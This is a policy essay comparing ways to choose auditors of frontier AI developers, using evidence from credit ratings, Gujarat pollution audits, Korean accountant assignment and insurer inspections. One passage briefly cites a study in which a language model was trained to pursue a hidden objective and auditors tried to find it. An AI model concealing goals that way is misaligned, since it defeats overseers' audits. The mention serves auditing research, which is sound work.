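The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets," in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system. As AI Frontiers summarizes the reasoning, legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep their standards current.

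This is a good argument for private auditors, but a state office could assign private auditors too. Supporters need further claims to show that the developer should choose the auditor.

One argument for letting developers choose their auditors is speed. They release new models every few months, and a company can hire an auditor it already knows faster than a public office can process the paperwork. But choosing the auditor is a small part of the work. An AAL-2 audit takes months, much of which the auditor would spend getting access and learning how the company operates. A public office choosing from four licensed auditors could pick one in a day. Keeping the same auditor would save more time, but an assigned auditor could also stay for several years.

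Developers also know which auditor would suit their systems. A company whose main danger is that its model could help people make biological weapons needs different experts from one whose agents can break into computers, and a public official might not see the difference. But a developer that knows its own weaknesses also knows which auditor is least likely to find them. The FRONTIER Act makes a poor match matter less by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while staying responsible for the whole, so the lead auditor doesn't need every skill.

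Whether competition improves quality depends on what the buyer wants. A hospital choosing a laboratory wants accurate results because it will use them to treat patients. A developer seeking cover mainly needs a pass, and in the illustrative scheme a lenient auditor could charge double and still cost it far less than adding the missing safeguard. Competition might well produce faster tests and better security for the developer's secrets. Some developers would also choose a strict auditor to find their faults before those faults cause a disaster, but the public most needs strict audits of the developers least likely to choose them.

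The threat of a ruined reputation, which supporters can cite as a safeguard, deters auditors from leniency when the people who rely on their approval can reject it. An investor who distrusts an accountant, for example, can sell the shares. But a backstop would have to honor a pass from any licensed auditor, so a developer would get the same $19 billion of protection with a pass from the least respected auditor as with one from the best. The law professor Frank Partnoy similarly argued that once regulations gave certain credit ratings legal force, issuers would buy them for that force even if investors learned nothing from them.

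The last defense is that licensing keeps out bad auditors, so letting developers choose among the rest does little harm. The harm depends on how much the licensed auditors differ. Suppose the four auditors in the illustrative scheme would pass an unsafe developer 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the time, and the licensing office allows rates up to 25%. Random assignment gives an unsafe developer a 15% chance of a false pass. If the developer can choose and knows which auditor is the most lenient, its chance is 25%. Since a false pass commits the public to at least $190 million a year, the extra 10 percentage points cost the public an expected $19 million or more a year for each unsafe developer, over nine times what the developer spends on audits.

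Nobody has measured these error rates for AI auditors, and a developer might not know which auditor is easiest to pass, though published reports would help it find out. A stricter licensing standard would also shrink the difference, but an official can't enforce a 10% limit without knowing how often each auditor is wrong.

### Evidence from credit ratings

AI auditing is too new to show how much these incentives matter, but credit rating agencies have a much longer record. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower, known as the issuer, is to repay. Issuers want high grades because they lower the interest they must pay. Originally, investors paid the agencies for subscriptions to their ratings. Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

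In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the four-year gap between those changes to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings served as a benchmark. Economic changes that made bonds safer or riskier should have moved both agencies' ratings. While S&P still charged investors, it rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

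Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit. This is roughly what the inequality for leniency predicts, since higher expected fees mean a larger F. The higher ratings were not necessarily worse, because S&P might have been too harsh before, or issuers might have started to give it better information once they were paying customers. Better information could account for some of the pattern, since weak borrowers have more to explain, but it doesn't so easily account for the link with fees.

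The study is better evidence about payment than about choice, but it cannot fully separate the two, because an issuer that pays an agency can also threaten to stop paying. For an AI backstop, the study suggests that banning fees that depend on the audit's result would not be enough.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied ratings by Moody's and S&P, which had long dominated the market, as a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare the older agencies' ratings under more and less competition, using data from 1995 to 2006.

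Becker and Milbourn found that ratings from Moody's and S&P became worse guides to risk in industries where Fitch competed more strongly. For a typical increase in Fitch's market share, the two agencies' ratings rose by roughly a tenth to a half of a step, where a step is the difference between, say, A and A+. Their ratings were also less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less accurately. The loss of predictive power matters more than the higher ratings, because an agency that raised every rating by half a step would still rank borrowers correctly, and investors could adjust.

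Fitch did not enter industries at random, though. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang attributed the association between Fitch's market share and higher ratings to unobserved differences between industries. Once they accounted for those differences, they found no evidence that competition inflated ratings. Their result weakens the 2011 paper's evidence that competition does harm. But supporters of developer choice would need evidence that competition made ratings stricter, and neither study found that.

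AI auditors would probably face more pressure than the rating agencies did. Moody's and S&P had thousands of issuers as clients, so few could hurt an agency much by leaving. In the illustrative scheme, each developer accounts for a fifth of all spending on audits. Rating agencies also get regular evidence of their mistakes, because some bonds default every year and researchers can compare the defaults with the ratings. An AI backstop might run for a decade without a single case to study. Its administrator would have to measure the auditors' accuracy through back-checks, and someone other than the developer would need to choose who did them.

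## Auditors assigned by the state and paid from a levy

A government could have private firms audit AI developers without letting the developers choose their auditors or pay them directly. A public office would assign a licensed auditor to each developer, and the fee would come from a common fund, financed by a compulsory levy on every developer in the scheme. Economists have tested most of this arrangement on factories in India, where it made auditors far more honest. South Korea has assigned accountants to companies for decades, with less clear results.

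### How it would work

The office would license a pool of auditors after checking their skills, security and financial ties, then match them with developers. A lottery is hard to rig, but it might pick an auditor without the right skills. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audit systems in nine high-risk industries and suggested appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. The office could combine the two methods by drawing lots among auditors with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The illustrative scheme has only four auditors, though, so some draws might include just one or two.

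Each assignment would probably last several years, and the developer could neither end it early nor extend it.

The office would set the fee in advance, say $1 million for each AAL-2 audit, and pay it whatever the verdict. In the inequality for leniency, d (the effect of leniency on the auditor's chance of keeping the client) would then be zero. But a fixed fee creates a temptation to do less work, because the auditor keeps whatever it doesn't spend on the audit.

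Back-checks can make skipping work unprofitable for auditors. Suppose an auditor saves $400,000 by skipping half the work, and loses its license if the office finds out. The average auditor in the scheme earns $12.5 million over five years, so skipping the work loses money if the chance of discovery is above 3.2%. If the office back-checks one audit in five, the back-check has to expose the missing work only about one time in six. But if the auditor could earn most of that money elsewhere and would lose only $2.5 million, the chance of discovery must be above 16%, and the back-check has to expose the missing work more than four times in five.

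The office could therefore also hold back part of the fee and pay it only if a back-check confirms the auditor's findings. Careless auditors would then lose money even if they did not need the scheme's business.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

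The safeguards did not work. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking measurements.

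Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at 233 plants, chosen at random from 473 around Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 stayed under the old rules.

| | Old rules | Treatment, 2009 | Treatment, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
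| Back-checks | None until late 2010 | 20% of readings | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on the back-checks |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in 2010 they also measured a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. About six months after the last audits, a final survey measured emissions at 408 of the plants.

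Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. The back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, but few of the true readings did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The treatment cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked in both groups at once and reported more violations at plants in the treatment group than in the control group. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

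Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), almost entirely by polluting water less. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, since the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings many times the limit.

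An accurate report therefore helped when the plant had reason to fear the regulator's response. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers' report for a funder of impact evaluations, supports this with preliminary results from a parallel trial in which some plants received about twice as many government inspections. The regulator cited those plants more often but rarely imposed costly penalties, and their pollution did not fall significantly. A developer that fails an eligibility audit would lose its cover, which is a more immediate penalty, so accurate audits might have most effect on developers close to the pass mark.

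### Why the parts are hard to separate

All the changes applied at once to every plant in the treatment group. The plant could no longer choose or dismiss its auditor, and the auditor was paid from a new source, earned nearly twice the usual fee and knew there was a chance of a back-check. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so nobody can say how much of the 80% came from assignment.

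When pay for accuracy began in 2010, reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected back-check at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other plants under those rules.

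Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still get work, which would make the back-checks less effective. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor with little risk. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, an assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent the numbers. An AI scheme that copied only the levy or only the random assignment probably would not get the same result.

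The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Because the researchers drew the lots themselves, the trial did not test whether officials would draw them honestly.

### Checking an AI audit

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare the two numbers. A second team cannot check an AI auditor's main conclusion, that a developer is safe enough to cover, in the same way, because nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe. The developer's record won't soon show whether the auditor was right either, because most developers would go ten years without a disaster whether they were safe or not.

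The illustrative scheme would also produce far fewer audits to compare. It would yield ten reports a year, while the Gujarat auditors filed over 13,000 pollution readings in two years. If the office back-checked two reports a year, it would check each auditor about once every two years.

One substitute is to have a second team repeat the whole audit. This would catch an auditor that had skipped the work, but honest teams will sometimes disagree. Suppose one developer in ten is unsafe, and every team independently passes 20% of unsafe developers and fails 10% of safe ones by mistake. A second team that re-examined the developers that had passed would fail about 12% of them. Roughly five in six of those would be safe, so an office that punished the first auditor for every disagreement would mostly be punishing auditors who were right.

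Even accountants, who have detailed rules, often disagree. Asia Economy's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System* reports a 2024 discussion in Seoul in which one participant said that expert panels on accounting disputes were rarely unanimous and often split three to two. When two AI audits disagree, the office should therefore check what the first team did, such as which records it read and which tests it ran, before deciding that its verdict was wrong.

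The office could instead plant a defect and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues credit the idea to the economist David Rahman, who imagined an owner secretly adding $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought the equivalent in Gujarat, asking factories to pollute more, might be impractical.

Before renewing auditors' licenses, a licensing office could test them on an AI model that no customer uses. The problems could resemble one from 2025, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed.

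Such a test would show whether an auditor can find a fault, but not whether it would report one in a real audit, because auditors who know they are being tested have good reason to report everything they find. To test their honesty, the office would have to hide a defect in a real audit, perhaps a false entry in a safety log. It would need the developer's help, and the developer could warn the auditor.

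The office could also limit back-checks to factual claims. A second team can establish whether a safeguard was switched on in the public product on a certain date, how many employees could copy the model, and whether a safety test gives the same score when rerun. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that audits are easier to perform and give clearer results when their scope and goals are precise. The office could pay a bonus for accurate facts and a flat fee for the rest.

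A bonus for factual accuracy would help prevent false passes based on invented or missing evidence, but a developer can get every fact right and still be dangerous. A large bonus might also push auditors toward questions that are easy to check. The most workable choice seems to be a small bonus combined with planted defects at license renewal, although it would remain mostly unknown whether an auditor's overall judgments are too lenient.

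### South Korea's assigned accountants

South Korea's government has assigned auditors to some companies but left the companies to pay them. According to *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013), the accountants' professional institute assigned every company's auditor until 1984. The government then let companies choose, because people thought that auditors with guaranteed work had no reason to improve. People soon blamed competition among auditors for poor audits too, and in 1991 regulators began assigning auditors to companies that seemed especially likely to pressure their auditors, such as those with heavy debts.

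After a series of accounting scandals, a reform extended assignment to ordinary listed companies from 2020. A company now chooses its auditor for six years, then a regulator assigns one for the next three. Companies can also get an assigned auditor for other reasons, such as preparing to list their shares. In 2025, 1,971 companies had assigned auditors, drawn from 51 firms, according to Asia Economy's *1,971 Companies Had Designated Auditors Last Year*.

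Researchers disagree about whether assignment improves audits. They cannot observe audit quality directly, so many estimate it from discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that depends on its managers' estimates. Unusually large discretionary accruals can suggest manipulation. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found lower discretionary accruals at companies with assigned auditors. Bae and colleagues reproduced that result, but it changed when they also compared the same companies in years with and without an assigned auditor. They found no consistent improvement in discretionary accruals or several other measures.

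Their result weakens the case for assignment, but it comes from a system that left auditors some reason to be lenient. Assignments usually lasted only a year or two, and 53% of companies retained the assigned auditor when they could choose again, so an auditor could hope to keep the client. Bae and colleagues separately examined assignments of more than three years, where that hope should have been weaker, and again found no clear improvement. But the state also assigned auditors to companies in trouble, and that trouble could itself have made their accounts worse.

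Another possible explanation is that Korean auditors already had reasons to be careful. The regulator reviewed the accounts of roughly a fifth of listed companies each year, regardless of who had chosen the auditor. In Gujarat, by contrast, officials gave audit reports little more than a formal review. Assignment may improve audits less where someone already checks the auditors' work.

Studies of the newer system are more favorable. In *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, Kim and Kim associate it with better financial reporting. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) found that quality rose under assigned auditors, especially where they put in more work, and fell after the assignments ended. But in general, assigned auditors did no better than freely chosen ones that had been with their clients equally long. This suggests some of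 the benefit came from having a new auditor, whoever chose it.

A study the Korean Accounting Association did for the government had a similar result. Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that the main improvement came in the year before an assigned auditor arrived. Business groups concluded that companies had tidied their accounts because a new auditor was coming.

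The effect on cost is clearer. Average fees for companies entering Korea's new system rose by 45% in 2020, while auditors' hours rose by 19%. Some of the increase may have corrected earlier underpayment, since these companies had been paying less than others. But a company with an assigned auditor cannot switch to another one, and Korea, unlike the Gujarat researchers, did not fix the fee. One company's fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million won in a year, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*. A state that assigns AI auditors should therefore also set their fees.

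Companies also complain that they are matched with unsuitable auditors. Regulators give each audit firm points, based mainly on its number of accountants and its quality controls. The firm with the most points gets the largest company, then loses some points before the next-largest company is assigned. The points are a poor measure of whether a firm knows the client's industry. At the Asia Economy discussion, one participant said that a new auditor needs one to two years to understand a large company, which is much of a three-year assignment. Asia Economy's *Financial Services Commission Announces Amendment to External Audit Regulations* reports that the government set up a task force in 2025 to give more weight to audit quality and industry expertise.

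### The American plan for credit ratings

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to the products they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to many structured products, which are securities that banks build from pools of mortgages and other loans. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board, with a majority of investors, to assign the agency that gave each structured product its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or a formula and considered the agencies' past accuracy, but it could not have asked issuers which agency they preferred. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings and could have bought more from agencies of their choice.

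House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the problem and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". That phrase left the SEC free not to create one, although Bae and colleagues describe the section as requiring it.

The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012. They set out the arguments for assignment and for several alternatives, but recommended only a public roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment rule, and there seems to be no formal decision explaining why. The best guide to its reasons is the objections that rating agencies, issuers and others raised during the process. Critics said that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that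 an assigned agency might not know the product. They also doubted that anyone could measure accuracy well enough to reward it. Some feared that investors would think the government endorsed assigned ratings, just when Congress was trying to get people to rely on ratings less.

The SEC already had a milder alternative in force. Its rules let rating agencies that an issuer had not hired see the same data as the agency it had hired, so that they could publish competing ratings. Few agencies did so, partly because nobody was paying them.

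The worry about endorsement matters less for an AI backstop, because the state would already be promising up to $19 billion based on the auditor's verdict. Accuracy would be even harder to measure for AI audits than for ratings. The American episode also suggests that a legislature that wants assigned auditors should write the assignment system into law. If it leaves the decision to an agency, the companies that benefit from choosing their auditors will have years to argue against assignment.

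### Dividing the levy

In the illustrative scheme, the ten yearly audits cost $10 million, and back-checks would add to that. In Gujarat, checking 20% of readings cost about $180 per plant, according to Duflo and colleagues. At that rate, checking all of them would have cost about $900, the same as the audit fee. If a full back-check of an AI audit also costs as much as the audit, two a year would cost $2 million. The levy would then have to raise $12 million a year, plus the office's running costs.

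Stein and colleagues recommend paying outside auditors from a mix of industry fees and public money. If developers paid the whole bill, the law could divide it equally, by revenue or by risk. The table compares these three methods for five invented developers, whose risks differ but still average 1% a year.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly chance of disaster | Equal share | Share by revenue | Share by risk |
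|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 1% | $2.4 million | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |
| B | $30 billion | 0.5% | $2.4 million | $3.6 million | $1.2 million |
| C | $20 billion | 1% | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| D | $8 billion | 0.5% | $2.4 million | $0.96 million | $1.2 million |
| E | $2 billion | 2% | $2.4 million | $0.24 million | $4.8 million |

Equal shares are simple and match the cost of the work, since each developer gets two audits, but they are hardest on small companies. Developer E would pay 0.12% of its revenue, twenty times A's rate. E could still afford this with $2 billion in revenue, but the same fee could deter a start-up with almost no revenue.

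Shares based on revenue avoid this problem, and the office could take the figures from accounts that companies already prepare. The law would have to define which revenue counts. A company that earns most of its money from advertising would want to count only revenue from its AI products, but that rule would give it a reason to book AI income elsewhere.

The levy is too small to change E's behavior even if it is charged by risk, which looks fairest because E is the most dangerous. If E spent $20 million a year on a safeguard that halved its risk to 1%, its share of the levy would fall from $4.8 million to $3 million. E would recover only $1.8 million of the $20 million, although the state's expected cost for E would fall by $190 million.

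A risk-based levy would also need someone to estimate each developer's risk, probably from the auditors' reports. Any finding could then change what a developer paid, which would give it another reason to dispute the finding. It seems better to divide the cost of audits among developers by revenue and charge for risk through the backstop premium, which would be much larger than the levy.

However the law divides the cost, developers should pay in advance and the fund should hold enough for several years. A developer that could delay its payment until after the verdict would regain some of the influence the levy was meant to remove. So would an industry that could persuade legislators to cut the office's budget every year.

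### Objections to assigned auditors

Critics say that auditors with guaranteed work will stop trying to improve. Korea gave up universal assignment for this reason, and the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry makes the same complaint about the current system. The office could respond by giving more audits to firms that do well on back-checks and catch planted defects, so that they compete for its approval instead of the developers'. And competition for clients doesn't reliably produce careful work. Asia Economy's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection* reports that average audit hours at Korean listed companies fell from 2,458 in 2022 to 2,348 in 2025, and that the government worried that competition for clients was the cause.

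Under the same Korean plan, the opinions of audited companies would count toward auditors' scores. These companies may know best whether an auditor was slow or incompetent, but an auditor that needs their good opinion has a reason to be lenient, so d is no longer zero.

Politicians could also misuse the power to assign auditors. A minister might send a lenient auditor to a favored company and a harsh one to a company that had criticized the government. This would be difficult if the office held its lottery in public and published the list of eligible auditors beforehand. But a minister who controlled the licenses could still decide who was on the list. The office would need some protection from dismissals and budget cuts, like that of a central bank.

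Poor fit is harder to solve without giving some choice back to the developer. In Korea, a company can in some cases ask for a different auditor from the same or a higher group of firms. Some participants in the Seoul discussion wanted regulators to offer each company several names. Both ideas would be risky in an AI scheme. In the earlier example of four unequal auditors, an unsafe developer had a 15% chance of a false pass under random assignment and 25% under free choice. If the office drew two names and let the developer pick the more lenient auditor, the chance would be about 21%. If the developer could reject the first auditor and have another drawn, it would be 20%. Either change would lose at least half the benefit of random assignment.

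The office could instead let a developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a missing skill, and decide whether the objection is valid. It could also add a specialist to the team and keep the lead auditor.

Developers will also worry about their secrets, because an assigned auditor might have worked for a rival last year. With four auditors and five developers, at least one auditor must audit two competing companies. This would also be true if developers chose their own auditors, but they could then avoid the firm they trusted least. Back-checks would add to the risk by bringing in a second team.

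Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have strong confidentiality practices, and the office could make these a condition of the license. It could require auditors to use separate teams for rival developers and to leave the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. Back-checkers could work there too, and look only at the records behind the claims they were checking. A developer could object to a particular auditor if it had good reason to think the auditor's security was weak. The office would have to examine such objections carefully, because a developer could also raise them to avoid a strict auditor.

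## Inspectors appointed by insurers

Several scholars have proposed that insurers should choose the inspectors, pay them and dismiss them for poor work. They propose this because an insurer pays the first part of any claim, so it might lose money if an inspector passes an unsafe developer, while an office that assigns auditors would lose none of its own. The developer would still choose its insurer, so the arrangement only helps if insurers want strict inspections and can insist on them.

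### The case for using insurers

AI Frontiers proposes replacing developer-hired auditors with mandatory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their judgments of risk. An insurer that wrongly passes a developer may have to compensate the victims, whereas an IVO that does so still earns its fee. In an article for the Cato Institute, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue draw a similar contrast between insurers and government regulators, whose pay does not depend on their performance.

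After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed that insurers, rather than companies, appoint and pay financial auditors. *A proposed corporate governance reform* (Ronen, 2006) describes a system in which a company would buy insurance that paid its shareholders if false accounts cost them money. The insurer would first review the company's risks and set a premium, and the company would publish the premium and the amount of cover. If the auditor objected to the accounts, the insurer could withdraw the cover or renegotiate it.

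Ronen expects auditors to be stricter under this system because a careless one could lose every client the insurer had given it. He would let the company pick from a list of auditors the insurer had approved, since the company knows best what expertise its audit needs. A developer picking from a list of licensed IVOs would have a similar choice, except that Ronen's list would come from the insurer, which pays for mistakes.

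Joshua Ronen's idea remains untested. The Economist called it "the most elegant solution" to the auditor's conflict of interest, in an article excerpted on NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014), but no insurer had offered to sell the cover.

Both proposals assume that the insurer bears the loss, can judge the risk, can refuse cover, and does not win customers by inspecting less. A public backstop weakens the first assumption because its purpose is to take most of the loss away from insurers.

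### How much the insurer must stand to lose

Suppose an insurer in the illustrative scheme could pay $5 million a year for a deeper inspection than the two required audits. The developer would fix the faults found, cutting its yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. The expected loss would fall by $40 million a year, eight times the cost of the inspection. The table shows how much of that saving the insurer would receive.

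| What the insurer pays in a $20 billion disaster | Its yearly saving from the inspection | Worth $5 million to the insurer? |
|---|---|---|
| The first $1 billion | $2 million | No |
| The first $2 billion | $4 million | No |
| The first $1 billion and 15% of the rest | $7.7 million | Yes |
| All $20 billion | $40 million | Yes |

An insurer liable only for the first $1 billion of a loss will not buy the inspection. If it also pays 15% of the loss above $1 billion, its total share is $3.85 billion and the inspection saves it more than it costs. The insurer breaks even on the inspection when its share is $2.5 billion, which is the first $1 billion plus about 8% of the rest.

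Even with the 15% share, insurers would not pay for some worthwhile inspections. Suppose a second $5 million inspection would cut the chance of disaster from 0.8% to 0.7%. It would reduce expected losses by $20 million overall, but the insurer's by only $3.85 million, which is less than the inspection costs. An insurer that bears $3.85 billion of a $20 billion loss will pay only for checks that save at least five times their cost overall. If it bears only $1 billion, the checks must save at least twenty times their cost.

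Ronen's plan has a similar weakness. He expects companies to buy cover equal to their expected loss, which in this example would be 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. The insurer would then pay only a hundredth of the losses from an actual disaster, and the first inspection would save it $400,000 a year. Logue, who has studied when courts should hold insurers liable for careless inspections, treats cover for less than the full loss as a case where the insurer's interests differ from everyone else's.

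An insurer with a small share also has little reason to refuse an unsafe customer. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked insurers what they would charge for catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and reports that the price would be roughly 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). At 6%, cover for the first $1 billion would cost a developer $60 million a year. If an inspector found that this developer had a 2% yearly chance of disaster, twice the normal figure, the insurer would expect to pay $20 million a year in claims. It could accept the developer and still expect a profit before its other costs, while the state's expected cost would rise to $380 million a year.

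At that price, the insurer would expect to lose money only if the yearly chance of disaster exceeded 6%. At 6%, the state's expected cost would be $1.14 billion. An insurer's willingness to cover a developer is therefore weak evidence that the developer meets the scheme's safety requirements. The law would have to set a pass mark and forbid insurers from covering developers that fell below it, at any premium.

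### Boilers and nuclear plants

Steam boiler insurance comes closest to satisfying all four assumptions. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold insurance and regular inspections together. Its inspectors climbed inside boilers, looked for worn plates, tested safety valves and told owners what to repair. Owners who ignored them could lose their coverage. For much of its history the company spent more on inspections than on claims.

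A boiler explosion often wrecked the customer's own factory, and the insurer paid for much of the damage, so it gained a good part of what its inspections saved. Inspectors also learned which defects were dangerous from the hundreds of boiler explosions that happened in the United States each year around 1900. AI inspectors have no comparable record of disasters to learn from.

Many states now accept a boiler inspection report from an insurer's inspector in place of a visit by a state official, provided that the inspector has passed an exam and holds an official commission. Inspectors judge boilers against a public standard, because the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code in 1915 and states wrote it into law. An AI backstop could work the same way, with insurers choosing the inspectors and the state controlling the license and the standard.

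Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers. Over the same period, manufacturers began to use better steel, states passed safety laws and many factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. Owners who bought insurance may also have been more careful to begin with.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison for rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, covers plants' liability to the public and is the only provider of the cover the law requires. Trout reports that ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium according to an engineering rating. An ANI premium can therefore fall when an operator runs its plant more safely, unlike the old federal indemnity fee.

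ANI was already insuring operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Trout concedes that this supports the skeptics' view, but adds that nobody knows how many such accidents would have happened without ANI.

After the accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. A company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's findings affect the premium. INPO relies mostly on pressure from other operators, but Trout describes one case in which it got a plant owner's top executives removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

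Insurers also judged nuclear risk fairly well with little data. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), in the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. That was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. But the insurers were estimating the risk of one kind of machine, which changed slowly. AI models change much faster, so an estimate for last year's models may be badly wrong for this year's.

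Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also deserves some credit, since it inspects plants and can revoke their licenses. Trout himself cites the view that operators keep policing one another partly because they fear stricter regulation.

NEIL, the nuclear mutual, also has a stronger incentive to inspect carefully than an AI insurer would. It mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of long shutdowns, so its inspections save its members money. Most victims of an AI disaster would probably be outsiders, and the state would compensate them for losses above the attachment point.

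Nuclear operators have had to share the cost of one another's large public claims since 1975, but they would pay only after an accident. Trout points out that they did not create a mutual or a serious inspection body until after Three Mile Island, when they had begun paying premiums in advance. An AI industry pool that collected money only after a disaster might be equally slow to make developers watch one another.

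### Why cyber insurers inspect so little

Insurers that compete for customers and cannot easily see the risk can fail to reward safer customers, as has happened in cyber insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most cyber insurers have relied on long questionnaires. A customer might truthfully answer that it uses encryption, but the form often doesn't show whether the encryption is set up properly. Insurers therefore base most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may save nothing.

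Insurers could send experts to inspect companies. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many don't, because brokers and customers want the process to be quick and unobtrusive, and an insurer that insists on more may lose business to one that asks for less. A developer could therefore choose a lenient insurer, just as it could choose a lenient auditor if it appointed its own.

The insurers also struggled to predict their losses. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. CSIS adds that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers said about their security.

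An insurer may even prefer not to know about a customer's weaknesses. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, draws on its writer's work in cyber insurance to report that an insurer can face a professional negligence claim if it finds a weakness in a customer's network and fails to act on it. Customers also have reason to resist inspection, since the insurer might use what it finds to dispute a later claim.

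After an attack, insurers often supply lawyers who try to keep the investigators' findings out of court. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that this can leave even insurers unsure which safeguards were in place during the attack. Keeping the findings out of court may reduce what the customer has to pay victims, but it makes the next attack harder to prevent. This is another reason for inspectors to send every report to the scheme's administrator as well as to the insurer.

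Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity. He also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers can make a profit by charging enough to cover their claims, even if they don't prevent any attacks.

Scanning might help less with AI. The Insurance Thought Leadership article points out that an insurer can test from outside whether a public chatbot resists malicious instructions, but cannot see what an AI agent has permission to do or who must approve its decisions. An inspector would need access inside the company to find out, and cyber customers have resisted that kind of access.

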